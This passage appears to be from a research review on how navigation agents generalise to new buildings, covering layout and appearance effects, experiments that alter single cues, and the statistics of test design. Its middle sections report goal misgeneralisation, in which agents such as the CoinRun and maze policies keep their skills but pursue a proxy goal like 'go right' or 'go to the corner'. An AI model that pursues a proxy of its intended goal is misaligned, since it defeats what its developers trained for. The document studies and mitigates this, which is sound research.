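A generator can produce any number of layouts that share the same unrealistic features. Liu, He and colleagues also trained policies in scenes from UrbanSim, an older simulator that builds streets from six templates. They used the same numbers of layouts and versions as for the scenes from videos. Adding layouts barely helped, and a policy trained on 160 UrbanSim scenes succeeded in only 9.1% of episodes in the artists' scenes. On real streets, the wheeled robot succeeded in 18.8% of attempts after this training and 77.1% after training on the scenes from videos. Because the 32 UrbanSim layouts were built from six templates, they may be far less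 varied than one would expect of 32 layouts.

Lan and colleagues found a similar problem indoors. They trained the same map-predicting network on different collections and tested it in the same scanned homes from HM3D, one of the collections in the comparison:

| Training maps | Source | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| ProcTHOR | Thousands of houses generated from rules | 55.2% |
| Matterport3D | 56 scanned buildings | 58.6% |
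| HM3D | 80 scanned homes | 59.6% |
| Matterport3D and HM3D | 136 scanned buildings | 61.9% |
| NaviScale | 24,000 real floor plans with scanned rooms | 64.3% |

HM3D has an advantage because its training and test homes come from the same collection, and NaviScale shares some of that advantage because many of its furnished rooms come from HM3D training homes. Matterport3D is a separate collection, which makes it a fairer comparison for ProcTHOR, and training on its 56 buildings still scored 3.4 points higher than training on ProcTHOR's thousands. The network learns where objects tend to be, so its performance would suffer directly if ProcTHOR's rules placed them differently from the way people do. An agent that only has to avoid walls might be affected less. This result doesn't contradict the earlier finding that ProcTHOR's houses help agents generalise, because they can be better than having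 few houses and still be worse than real ones.

Generated houses can also be better for training than real scans. Liu, Qin and Wan used an image generator to propose furniture arrangements and software to turn them into 3D rooms, then connected three to five rooms along a corridor to make each house. They trained an object-goal agent in 40, 80 or 120 houses from each of several sources. The agent builds a labelled map and learns where to search next by reinforcement learning, again with PPO. They trained every version for two million steps and tested it in 36 unseen scanned homes.

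The untrained search policy succeeded in 29.7% of episodes. Training in the generated houses raised this to 35.3% on average, 1.7 times the gain from training in the same number of real scans. The generated houses produced larger gains at all three house counts, even though the real scans came from the same collection as the test homes.

To find out why, the researchers kept the rooms and furniture but placed the furniture at random, which removed most of the advantage. They attribute the advantage to realistic organisation, but random furniture also tends to block the floor, so the agent could search only part of the house during training. The experiment shows that arrangement matters, but it doesn't separate the effect of learning where people put things from the effect of having room to practise.

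The advantage of generated houses over real scans may likewise come more from practice than from resemblance to real homes. In the generated houses, the agent ended 92% of training episodes by deciding to stop, compared with 75% in the scans, so it completed more of its searches. If that explains the gain, the best training houses need not be the ones most like the test homes.

In a second experiment, Liu, Qin and Wan gave an already trained agent a little extra training and tested it on unfamiliar goal categories in real scans. Its success rate rose from 48.3% to 48.6% after extra training in generated rooms, and fell to 47.6% after extra training in real scans it had already trained in. With 864 test episodes, differences this small could easily be noise. Adding tall wardrobes that hid the goal raised success to 49.5%, a plausible effect, but the evidence for it is not much stronger.

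### How far these studies isolate layout

The studies differ in how the agent learned and in what else changed along with the layout:

| Study | Training | What changes with more layouts | Amount of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lan and colleagues | Supervised | Floor plans | Fixed |
| *Data Scaling for Navigation in Unknown Environments* | Imitation | Layout, looks, ground and traffic | Fixed in one comparison |
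| *LightNav-0* | Imitation, then reward | Layout, looks and furniture | Not specified |
| Liu, He and colleagues | Reward | Layout, looks and types of object | More scenes, probably equal practice |
| Liu, Qin and Wan | Reward | Layout and furniture | More houses, equal practice |

These studies all found that training in new places helps more than collecting more data from old ones, at least once an agent has had a reasonable amount of practice in each. This supports the part of Wu and colleagues' conclusion about training, that agents need many structurally different scenes. There is less evidence that layout is the reason, because only Lan and colleagues vary the floor plans while keeping appearance and the source of the furniture constant, and their network doesn't learn from reward.

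The two studies that train purely from reward don't fill this gap. In the street scenes, varying looks and varying layout both helped, but nobody compared their benefits for equal effort. The generated houses differ from real scans in so many ways that their advantage is weak evidence about floor plans in particular. Varied layouts probably also help agents that learn from reward, as the maze results of Cobbe and colleagues and of Jestel and colleagues suggest. But nobody has measured how much they help in furnished buildings, compared with new furniture or new paint.

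Nor does steady improvement show that an agent has learned how places are organised. Imagine one that treats every new place like the most similar place in its training. As the training set grows, a close match becomes more likely, so this agent improves too. If places vary in *d* independent ways, the typical distance to the nearest of *n* training places shrinks roughly in proportion to

$$n^{-1/d}$$

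If failures are proportional to that distance, they follow a power law, and an exponent of 0.229 corresponds to between four and five ways in which places can vary. Real places surely vary in more ways than that, and nothing suggests that the pavement robots work like this. But an agent that relies on resemblance could produce the same curve as one that has learned general rules, so telling them apart requires changing particular cues and observing how the agent responds.

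## Experiments that alter one cue to find what a policy relies on

Suppose every house in a collection, including those held out for testing, has its kitchen at the back. One agent looks for a stove, and another heads away from the front door. If both reach the kitchen equally fast, they earn the same score in the training and held-out houses. Testing them in a thousand more houses from that collection would not tell them apart.

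More generally, if two policies π₁ and π₂ act alike in every scene that the training and test distributions can produce, then

$$R(\pi_1, p_{\text{train}}) = R(\pi_2, p_{\text{train}}), \qquad R(\pi_1, p_{\text{test}}) = R(\pi_2, p_{\text{test}})$$

and their generalisation gaps are equal as well. To tell them apart by their behaviour, we need a scene in which they act differently, such as a house with the kitchen at the front. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, call such scenes distinguishing. In a distinguishing scene, an agent can pursue a proxy goal ("go to the back") perfectly and still earn less than the best possible reward for the true goal ("find the kitchen").

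### The moved coin

The best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a platform game by Cobbe and colleagues. The coin is always at the far right, so "get the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents with PPO on 100,000 generated levels, far more than Cobbe's agents had needed to do as well on new levels as on training levels. They then put the coin in a random reachable place.

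The agent still avoided the enemies and obstacles and reached the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin on the way. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than what its training rewarded. They contrast it with capability failure, in which the agent gets stuck or dies.

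A high success rate alone doesn't show that an agent is seeking the coin. *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) describes a repeat of the experiment in which a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.1% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.5%. The coin is often on the way to the end of the level, so an agent can get it without seeking it. The small difference between the two agents may only mean that the standard agent died less often.

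Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly reduced how often the agents ran past the coin, and higher percentages reduced it further. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) scattered the coin over only the last 20% of each level during training, and the agent still learned to find coins anywhere in a level.

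### The moved cheese

The second experiment is closer to navigation in buildings. The agent is a mouse in a generated maze, and the reward is a piece of cheese. Langosco and colleagues always put the cheese in the upper right corner during training. When they moved it elsewhere, the agent ignored it and went to the corner.

Every maze was new, and the agent still found a path through the walls. In this report's terms, it had layout transfer but had not learned the goal concept. It would have passed an ordinary held-out test, with new walls and the cheese in its usual corner.

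The researchers then let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the corner and widened the region step by step. The agents got better at finding cheese in the rest of the maze, but they kept relying on its usual position until the region was quite large. This result is less encouraging than the coin result.

To say that an agent "kept its skill" is partly a judgement about its behaviour, and Langosco and colleagues proposed a way to make it precise. For a path *τ*, they compare two probabilities. One, *p*<sub>agt</sub>(*τ*), is the probability of the path averaged over agents that each pursue some goal. The other, *p*<sub>dev</sub>(*τ*), is its average over simple "devices" that only react to the square in front of them. Goal misgeneralisation then means low reward together with

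$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$$

They tried this on artificial paths in a 20×20 grid. The calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that paths leading to the goal's old position were goal-directed, and 0.07 for the paths of a walker that had lost its way. It quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so the evidence for the coin and the maze is still the agents' observed behaviour.

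### Finding out which wrong rule

An agent that misses the coin has not learned "get the coin", but it could be following one of several other rules. In CoinRun the coin sits next to a wall, so the agent might have learned to go to the wall. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and walked through it every time, so "move right" fits its behaviour better than "go to the wall".

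PPO also trains a second network, the critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. So the two networks learned to rely on different cues in the same training, and anyone who examined only the critic would have got the policy's rule wrong.

In another maze experiment, the agent was trained with a yellow diagonal line in a random place as the reward, then tested with a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Neither choice was wrong, because training had given the agent no reason to prefer colour or shape, so the result suggests which feature such networks pick up most easily.

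Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied that question on a much larger scale. They used PPO to train 108 agents in generated 8×8 mazes, each to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Twelve agents trained on one object, and 96 trained on one and then another. They then placed each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects in new mazes and recorded which object each agent reached first across 100 episodes.

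Brown and Young scored each agent's preference for each object, much like a chess rating, and these scores correctly predicted the favourite in about 90% of held-out pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour, the opposite of the result with the gem, but the estimated effects of individual features overlapped. Red and blue had a stronger effect than a diamond shape, while a cross had by far the strongest effect and black the weakest. Whether an agent follows colour or shape therefore seems to depend on which colours and shapes are on offer, so a single pair like the gem and the line is weak evidence about the general case.

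They also found that after training on a second object, agents were still drawn to features of the first, even when those features no longer brought any reward. Predicting what a policy will do when cues conflict therefore requires knowing more than its latest training task.

### How rare the exceptions can be

Real training sets usually contain some exceptions, such as a few houses with the kitchen at the front. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that a small share of exceptions may not be enough. Let *α* be the share of these distinguishing scenes in training, with the return scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

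1. In the other scenes, an agent that pursues the proxy goal does as well as the best possible agent.
2. In the distinguishing scenes it can lose at most 1 per scene, so its average loss is at most *α*.
3. Training in practice stops at a policy whose average return is within some margin *ε* of the best.
4. If *α* ≤ *ε*, that policy may be one that pursues the proxy goal everywhere.

When 2% of the coins in CoinRun are moved, an agent that always runs right would lose less than 1% of the return, because it hits more than half of the moved coins by accident. That small loss was still enough to change what Langosco's agents learned. The proof shows only that the wrong policy is possible, so it takes experiments to find out how many exceptions an agent needs to avoid learning it.

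Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured this in three small grid worlds. When the proxy was a corner of the maze, agents trained in the ordinary way went to the corner until about 10% of training mazes had the cheese elsewhere. When the proxy was a dish that usually held the cheese, agents stopped relying on it once the cheese was elsewhere in 1% of training mazes. In the third world, agents had to collect keys to open chests, and they collected more keys than they could use until the proxy and the goal differed in about 10% of training mazes.

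The researchers then changed how training scenes are chosen. The regret of a policy in a scene is the difference between the best possible return there and the return that the policy gets:

$$G(\pi, c) = \max_{\pi'} J(\pi', c) - J(\pi, c)$$

An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret in scenes where the cheese is away from the corner. Finding high-regret scenes and repeating them in training therefore gives the agent more of these exceptions to learn from. When 1% of scenes in the corner task were exceptions, ordinary training failed but every version of this method worked. The strongest version, which also edited scenes to make similar ones, worked in all three worlds at every share of exceptions tested, down to one in 100,000. However, it had to be given the best possible return in each scene to calculate regret. When it estimated that return from the agent's own attempts, it did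 worse than ordinary training in the world with keys and chests.

### Inside the maze network

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined the internals of one of Langosco's mouse agents, which had trained with the cheese anywhere in the 5×5 block of squares at the top right. They first watched it in about 5,000 mazes where the paths to the cheese and to the top-right corner split at a square they call the decision square.

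The agent reached the cheese in 71% of these mazes, so it did not simply go to the corner. Using three distances, including the one between the cheese and the corner, the researchers could predict its choice 82% of the time. It was more likely to go for cheese that was close in a straight line, even after they accounted for walking distance. The agent was therefore responding to how near the cheese looked, even though cheese just behind a wall can be a long walk away.

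The network processes the image in layers. About halfway through, it has 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid of numbers that corresponds roughly to a map of the maze. By looking at these grids, the researchers found 11 channels with high values where the cheese was. To check that the policy uses them, they swapped values between mazes:

1. They ran the network on one maze and recorded the likeliest action at the decision square.
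2. They ran it on another maze and copied the values of the 11 channels.
3. They ran the first maze again with the copied values in place and checked whether the likeliest action had changed.

Inserting values from a second maze into the network changed the action in 40% of 200 mazes when the second maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The 11% is an important control, because inserting foreign values can disturb a network whatever they mean. Many of the cases with no change are unsurprising, since two cheese positions often call for the same turn.

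The researchers could steer the agent by raising just one of the 32,768 numbers at that layer, in one channel. The agent then often headed for the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This worked best for squares near the route to the top right corner. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better than editing one, but moving the actual cheese worked better than either. The network must therefore also track the cheese in ways they had not found.

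We can't tell from behaviour alone whether an agent that walks past the cheese failed to detect it or detected it and went elsewhere. The channels tracked the cheese's position even in places where it had never been in training. When the researchers copied in values from a maze with the cheese far from its usual region, the agent tended to ignore that position, just as it often ignored real cheese there. This suggests that the network could locate the cheese well enough, but that the link from that location to the agent's movements failed to generalise.

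The 11 channels would have been much weaker evidence without the swaps, because a decoder can find information in a network that the policy never uses. The same doubt applies to the maps that Wijmans and colleagues decoded from their blind agents' memories, although a second agent did make good use of those memories.

Two other studies disrupted the internal activity of navigation agents. Dwivedi, Roig and colleagues (2022), in *What do navigation agents learn about their environment?*, found that PointGoal and object-goal agents encode which nearby places they can reach and whether the target is visible, and that switching off certain individual neurons changed their behaviour dramatically. Li and Liu (2025), in *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments*, trained a recurrent agent by reward in generated mazes. Disturbing the parts of its activity most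 closely related to its movements made its navigation much worse. These results show that the agents need the disrupted activity, but the test is less specific than a swap, which also lets researchers predict where the agent should go instead.

### Replacing what the agent sees in real buildings

Rooms in a scanned building are harder to move than the cheese in a maze. Zhang, Tan and Bansal (2020), in *Diagnosing the Environment Bias in Vision-and-Language Navigation*, instead changed the form in which the agent received its camera images. Their agents follow written directions, such as leaving the dining room and turning left, by moving between fixed viewpoints in Matterport3D buildings. They learned only by imitating correct routes, with no reward.

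On the R2R benchmark, the standard agent succeeded in 56.1% of episodes in training buildings and 47.5% in new ones. The researchers first looked for explanations other than vision. Directions for the new buildings were no more unusual than those for the old ones, and the agent did worse in new buildings even when the directions were equally close to its training examples. They then trained an agent without images, using only the directions and the network of viewpoints. It succeeded in 38.5% of episodes in training buildings and 41.0% in new ones, so it did no worse in new buildings.

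The agent with images scored 17.6 points higher than the one without them in the training buildings, but only 6.5 points higher in new ones.

The standard agent receives 2,048 numbers for each view, called ResNet features, from a network pretrained to classify photographs. These numbers carry a lot of detail about colour and texture. The researchers replaced them with more abstract descriptions and trained the same agent again. They also ran the comparison on R4R, a variant with longer routes. These are the success rates in per cent:

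| Description of each view | R2R, training buildings | R2R, new buildings | R4R, training buildings | R4R, new buildings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet features | 56.1 | 47.5 | 54.6 | 30.7 |
| Probabilities of 1,000 object labels | 47.1 | 48.2 | 28.7 | 28.9 |
| Areas of detected objects | 55.9 | 50.0 | 48.8 | 32.0 |
| Predicted area of each category | 52.6 | 53.3 | 38.0 | 34.3 |
| True area of each category | 55.6 | 56.2 | 47.6 | 35.9 |

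The 1,000 object labels nearly closed the gap on both benchmarks, but mostly by making the agent worse in the training buildings. The last row is much better evidence. There the agent receives 42 numbers per view, giving the true share of the image taken up by walls, beds, doors and so on. On R2R it did about as well as it had in the training buildings and 8.7 points better in new ones, though the new layouts were just as unfamiliar as before.

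Zhang, Tan and Bansal conclude that the look of the buildings causes the gap, and for R2R their evidence is good. Their conclusion fits the House3D experiment, in which more training houses clearly helped only the agents with segmentation masks. It also means that an agent may fail in a new building for reasons other than the floor plan. On R4R, however, a gap of 11.7 points remained even with true categories, about half the original, so something besides colour and texture must matter on longer routes.

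The test also gives layout less chance to cause trouble than most navigation tasks do, because the agent neither searches nor steers around furniture.

The result could also mean that an agent uses wallpaper to recognise a training building and then recalls a route through it. Removing the wallpaper would then close the gap even though the agent had memorised the layout. The researchers' own data don't rule this out. In one experiment, they trained agents on some floors of the training buildings and tested them on others. Success was 62.5% on routes that crossed the training routes, 47.8% on the other floors of the same buildings, and 42.4% in new buildings. Most of the drop occurred when agents moved to unfamiliar floors of the same buildings, where both the rooms and their arrangement were different.

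### Small changes to current systems

A recent test in a simulated house changed only where the robot started. *BEHAVIOR-Spatial Benchmark* (2026) reports that a policy succeeded in 19 of 20 episodes when it started in the region used in training, and in none of 20 when it started from new places in the kitchen. The policy is a vision-language-action model, a type that usually learns from demonstrations. A difference this large is unlikely to be chance, even with 20 episodes per condition. The test doesn't establish the cause, since the robot also had trouble with narrow doorways and some routes from the kitchen may be harder to drive.

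The same benchmark includes an object-handling test similar to the one with the moved coin. The policy was told to take the largest item, an oatmeal box, but it reached for a bag of chips, which had been its target in training.

It is harder to be sure that a failure reveals a shortcut when the images have been altered. A coin in the middle of a level is unusual but still looks like a coin, and Langosco's agent kept playing well when it was there. But a blurred or blanked image may be unlike anything the network has processed, so the agent may fail because the input is strange, not because it relied on what was removed.

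A changed action isn't always a failure. *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026) blurred the earlier images that instruction-following agents keep in memory, or replaced words in the directions with their opposites, and measured how much the next action changed. Blurring strongly changed the actions of one agent, CorrectNav. But when the agents navigated whole routes with only the current image intact, CorrectNav's success rate held up better than any other agent's. It evidently used its memory to choose actions but could recover without it.

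## How to design a test that separates the explanations

Experiments that alter one cue show whether a policy depends on that cue, but the losses from separate changes don't add up to the loss from changing everything together. When Srivastava and colleagues changed surfaces, lighting, sky, objects and clutter one at a time, the PPO agent's losses totalled 94 percentage points, enough to leave it with almost no success. When they changed everything at once, it lost 64 points. For TD-MPC2, the separate losses totalled 34 points and the joint loss was 45. A test that aims to explain success in new houses therefore has to change cues in combination as well as singly.

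### Crossing the three factors

Each part of the context *c* = (*a*, *ℓ*, *g*) can be familiar from training or new, which gives eight conditions:

- For a new appearance, the house gets new materials, lighting and furniture models, including a different model of the goal object, all in the same positions.
- For a new layout, the floor plan is new, but its furniture and surfaces come from the training houses.
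- For a new goal, the agent looks for a category that was present in the training houses but never served as a goal there.

The same trained policy goes through all eight conditions without further learning.

A test condition can also be harder for reasons unrelated to novelty. *Language-Grounded Semantic Target Navigation for Autonomous Surface Vehicles* (2026) describes a boat trained in one simulated port and tested in three others, always with the same magenta marker as its goal. Keeping the goal fixed separates the effect of a new location from that of a new goal. But the other ports also had narrower channels, more obstacles or a longer approach, so a lower score there could reflect a harder trip rather than an unfamiliar port.

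Researchers can reduce this problem by choosing episodes so that every condition has the same mix of path lengths, doorways to cross, goal sizes and numbers of goal objects. They can deal with most of what remains by training half the policies in one set of houses and half in another, and testing every policy in both sets. Each house is then familiar to half the policies and new to the rest, so an unusually difficult house lowers the average scores for both familiar and new houses. The same method works for goal categories, which matters because towels are harder to spot than beds.

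### A worked example

All the success rates in this table are invented. They describe two agents, in per cent:

| Appearance | Layout | Goal | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Familiar | Familiar | 92 | 92 |
| New | Familiar | Familiar | 88 | 52 |
| Familiar | New | Familiar | 52 | 88 |
| New | New | Familiar | 48 | 48 |
| Familiar | Familiar | New | 50 | 48 |
| New | Familiar | New | 46 | 46 |
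| Familiar | New | New | 48 | 46 |
| New | New | New | 44 | 44 |

An ordinary held-out house has a new appearance and layout but a familiar goal. Both agents score 92% in training and 48% in the held-out house, so the usual test doesn't distinguish them.

The main effect of a factor is the average over the four conditions where it is new, minus the average over the four where it is familiar. Agent A averages 48% in new layouts and 69% in familiar ones, so the main effect of layout is −21 points. Agent A's other main effects are −4 points for appearance and −23 for goal. Agent B's are −21 for appearance, −3 for layout and −24 for goal.

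In new layouts, Agent A finds new categories nearly as often as familiar ones (46% against 50%), so it recognises them about equally well. Its goal effect alone would wrongly suggest that it can't recognise new categories, which is why the interaction between layout and goal matters, meaning how far the effect of one depends on the other. A new layout lowers Agent A's success rate by 40 points when the goal is familiar but by only 2 when the goal is new. The agent does much better in familiar houses only when it has practised the goal there, as one would expect if it had stored routes.

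Agent B, by contrast, copes with new floor plans, but its score drops 40 points when a familiar goal has a new appearance, and it fails about as often on new categories. It has probably learned to recognise the particular beds and fridges in its training houses. Agent A needs to train on more floor plans, and Agent B on more varied objects.

Interactions between factors are easy to misread. *LightNav-0* tests its agent on its own benchmark, INSIGHT-Bench, which crosses five types of scene with five types of instruction. Success ranged from 74% in houses with instructions that gave a direction to 18% in institutions with instructions such as "the nearest chair". The paper infers an interaction because this range of 56 points exceeds the range across scene types (32) and across instruction types (20). But the range would be about 52 points even if the two effects simply added up. Comparing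 apartments with houses gives better evidence of an interaction, because the agent did 34 points better in apartments when it had to pick out the nearest or leftmost object, but 2 points worse when the instruction gave a direction.

### Controls

Success rates are hard to interpret without knowing how well simpler agents do in the same episodes, and how well any agent could do.

| Control | What it rules out |
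|---|---|
| An agent that acts at random | Success by luck, when goals are close or rooms are large |
| A blind agent, trained without a camera | Success that needs no sight |
| A wall-following program | Success from sweeping the whole house |
| A planner given the true map | Failures that no agent could avoid, such as unreachable goals |
| True labels supplied to the policy | Poor recognition mistaken for poor search |
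| The same policy given the wrong goal word | Success that doesn't depend on the goal |

A blind agent should be trained without vision from the start, because covering the camera of an agent trained with vision would give it an unfamiliar input.

If the planner fails despite knowing the map and the goal's position, the episode or its scoring is faulty, as the annotation errors in HM3D-OVON showed. Giving House3D's agent the wrong goal word would show how much its success with dining rooms depended on being told to find one.

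### Keeping the test houses new

A researcher has to hold out whole scenes for testing. If they instead shuffle all the episodes and set aside a tenth, the test episodes take place in the training houses with different starting points, and an agent can pass by using stored routes.

Splitting the data by scene can still put training layouts in the test set. One floor plan furnished in eight ways counts as eight scenes, and two flats in the same block may have identical plans. Splitting by the largest unit that scenes share, such as the floor plan or the building, is safer. *ScheNav* (2026) splits its furnished layouts by floor plan, with 33,992 for training and others held out for validation.

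A test floor plan can also be nearly identical to a training plan. To find such pairs, a program can reduce every plan to a grid of free and blocked squares, rotate and mirror each test plan, and record its greatest overlap with any training plan. Researchers can then remove test plans whose overlap exceeds a chosen limit, much as Ivanitskiy and colleagues filter their mazes.

Plotting success against the overlap scores tests the resemblance explanation directly and requires no extra episodes. If an agent treats each new house like the most similar house in its training, it should do worse as the overlap falls, whereas an agent that has learned general rules should do about equally well at every level of overlap, provided the houses are equally difficult. A grid ignores room types, so the test should also compare houses by how their rooms connect.

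Even when the training and test houses are cleanly separated, they share any regularities of the collection they come from, such as kitchens that are always at the back. An agent that relies on one of these regularities can pass in all eight conditions. Detecting this requires either a moved-goal test or additional test houses from a different source. Results from the additional houses should be reported separately, because those houses differ from the original collection in many ways at once.

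### Why houses count for more than episodes

Episodes in the same house are not independent. If the bathroom is behind a narrow door, an agent may miss it from every starting point. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, work out what this kind of grouping does to the error for language-model agents that attempt each task several times. Their result carries over with houses as tasks and episodes as attempts. For *H* houses with *m* episodes in each, the variance of the measured success rate is

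$$\text{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{\tau^2}{H} + \frac{w}{Hm}$$

*τ*² is the variance of the true success rate across houses, and *w* is the average variance of a single episode within a house. Running more episodes per house shrinks only the second term.

The share of the total variance that lies between houses is the intraclass correlation, which *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) recommends as a measure of how stable an evaluation is:

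$$r = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + w}$$

When each episode is a success or a failure and the overall success rate is *p*, the total variance *τ*² + *w* equals *p*(1 − *p*). Substituting this into the first formula gives

$$\text{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{p(1-p)}{Hm}\,\big[1 + (m-1)\,r\big]$$

The part before the bracket is the usual variance for independent episodes. The bracket is called the design effect.

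For House3D's best agent, *p* = 0.358, with 2,000 episodes in 50 houses:

1. If the episodes were independent, the standard error would be √(0.358 × 0.642 / 2,000) = 0.0107, and the 95% interval would be about ±2.1 points.
2. There are 40 episodes per house. With an assumed correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 39 × 0.1 = 4.9.
3. The interval widens by √4.9 ≈ 2.2, to about ±4.65 points. The 2,000 episodes carry as much information as about 400 independent ones.

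The next table keeps the same success rate and correlation but changes the numbers of houses and episodes:

| Houses | Episodes per house | Total episodes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 2,000 | ±4.65 |
| 50 | 400 | 20,000 | ±4.25 |
| 200 | 10 | 2,000 | ±2.9 |
| 500 | 4 | 2,000 | ±2.4 |

Running ten times as many episodes in the same 50 houses barely narrows the interval, but spreading the original 2,000 episodes over 200 houses narrows it by more than a third.

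The true correlation may well be higher than 0.1. With everything repainted and refurnished, Srivastava and colleagues' PPO agent succeeded in 79% of episodes in one house and 4% in another. The averages for their five houses imply a correlation of roughly 0.4, though five houses give only a crude estimate. The interval would be about ±4 points if the 625 episodes were treated as independent, but it is about ±36 points if the five houses are treated as a sample of all houses. The researchers calculated their own intervals by resampling training runs within each house, so those intervals apply only to these five houses.

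Larger benchmarks have the same problem. The HM3D object-goal test in *Beyond Episodic Recall* (2026) has 2,000 episodes from only 20 scenes. If episodes in the same scene have a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 10.9, and a success rate near 75% has an interval of more than ±6 points. Miller (2024) found in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that allowing for related questions in language-model tests made the standard error up to three times as large. Miller recommends reporting the number of groups beside the number of questions, and navigation papers could similarly report the number of houses beside the number of episodes.

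### Comparing agents and repeating the training

Two agents usually find the same houses difficult. If both attempt the same episodes, researchers can subtract one agent's success rate from the other's in each house and average the differences. Let *σ*² be the variance of one agent's house averages and *k* the correlation between the two agents' averages. If *σ*² is the same for both, the variance of the mean difference is

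$$\text{Var}(\bar d) = \frac{2\sigma^2(1-k)}{H}$$

If two agents' scores in the same houses have a correlation of 0.5, comparing them there gives half the variance of a comparison in separate houses. *TopoExplore* (2026) uses this kind of paired design to compare navigation policies trained by imitation on different kinds of demonstration. All the policies share test episodes and training seeds, the numbers that fix a network's random starting weights and other chance events in training.

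In the eight-condition test, a repainted house can be paired with the original, and a new goal with a familiar goal in the same house. New and familiar layouts are different houses, so they can be paired only if the policies swap houses as described above.

The policy itself also depends partly on chance, because the same training with another seed gives a different policy. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) trained five algorithms 100 times each on a set of 26 Atari games. They found that reliable median scores would take 50 to 100 runs, while most published results for these games came from three to five. On ProcGen, which includes the Maze game, several methods published as improvements had only a 50–70% chance of beating the older method on a randomly chosen game.

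Few research groups can do 100 training runs, so Agarwal and colleagues recommend bootstrap intervals, which are calculated by recomputing the result on many random resamples of the runs. To make claims about new houses, researchers need to resample the houses too. Alternatively, they could use a mixed-effects model. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes one that estimates the differences between language models while giving each group of related questions its own random offset. In a navigation study, the mixed-effects model would give each house and each seed a random offset, and estimate the three main effects and their interactions.

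An interval for the average can still hide failed runs. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) trained PPO 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks. On one task, swinging up a pendulum, about 30% of the runs failed. More runs narrow the interval without making the next run less likely to fail. A navigation study with five seeds should therefore show all five results.

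### How current benchmarks compare

Two benchmarks from 2026 vary a lot, but mostly not the three factors in the design above.

*Beyond Isolation* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces OmniNavBench, whose instructions combine several tasks, such as finding an object and then following a person. Its 170 scenes are split into separate sets, 112 for training and 58 for testing. It varies the robot (wheeled, four-legged or humanoid), the phrasing of the instructions and the source of the scenes, half of which are synthetic and half scanned.

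Sun and colleagues found that all four systems they tested failed more often in the scanned scenes, and they attribute this to cluttered, irregular spaces. But scanned scenes also look different, so the comparison can't separate the effect of layout from that of appearance. The systems also used pretrained weights, and Matterport3D, the source of the scans, is widely used for training, so some test buildings may have been in some systems' training data.

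Success was also very low. The best result was 8.7%, by the OmniNav system on the four-legged robot, compared with 2.0% on the wheeled one. That is about nine successes versus two, in roughly 100 episodes each. The four-legged robot's routes also included stairs, which the other robots' routes mostly lacked. The main results include no random, blind or planning agent for comparison, so it is hard to tell how much of the failure comes from the difficulty of the test.

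*IntentionNav* (Qian, Li and colleagues, 2026) varies the goal description. The agent must work out what to look for from a request such as "I need to rinse these ingredients". Each of the 500 requests comes in four styles, with the scene, target and starting point unchanged, which makes for a clean paired comparison. Style made little difference, with average success between 24% and 27%.

The kind of clue mattered more. The success rate was 29% for episodes where the request mentioned an activity and 19% for those where it only described an object's function. But each request contains one main kind of clue, so the two groups also differ in their targets and scenes.

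The benchmark's most useful control replaces the request with the name of the object. With one of the three language models, this raised success from 28% to 45%, while the share of episodes in which the agent came within 2 m of the object at any point rose only from 71% to 78%. Like supplying true labels, this control isolates one step, here interpreting the request, and it shows that most of the remaining failures have another cause. The requests are spread over 176 scenes, about three per scene, so grouping them by scene would barely widen the confidence intervals. But the agent had no navigation training, so the benchmark has no familiar houses to compare with new ones.

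| Benchmark | Appearance | Layout | Goal | Other factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniNavBench | Changes with layout | Changes with appearance | Not isolated | Robot, phrasing |
| IntentionNav | Not isolated | Not isolated | Named or implied | Phrasing, kind of clue |

### The cost, and a smaller version

Running the tests takes much less computation than training the agents, even with eight conditions, hundreds of houses and several seeds. Suppose five policies each attempt five episodes per condition in 100 familiar and 100 new houses. Each house appears in four of the eight conditions, so there are 200 × 4 × 5 × 5 = 20,000 episodes. With a limit of 500 steps per episode, the tests take at most 10 million steps, a thirtieth of what Yokoyama and colleagues used to train one reinforcement-learning agent.

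Building the scenes takes more work. A program can repaint and refurnish generated houses, as Srivastava and colleagues did, but the walls of a scanned home are hard to move. Generated houses are therefore the practical choice for the eight conditions, and scanned homes can serve as the set from a different source.

The two invented agents would be indistinguishable if the test used the standard shortcut of running only four of the eight conditions, chosen so that each factor is new in two of them. With the training condition and the three conditions in which exactly two factors are new, both agents would show effects of between −21 and −24 points for all three factors, and their interactions would look like main effects.

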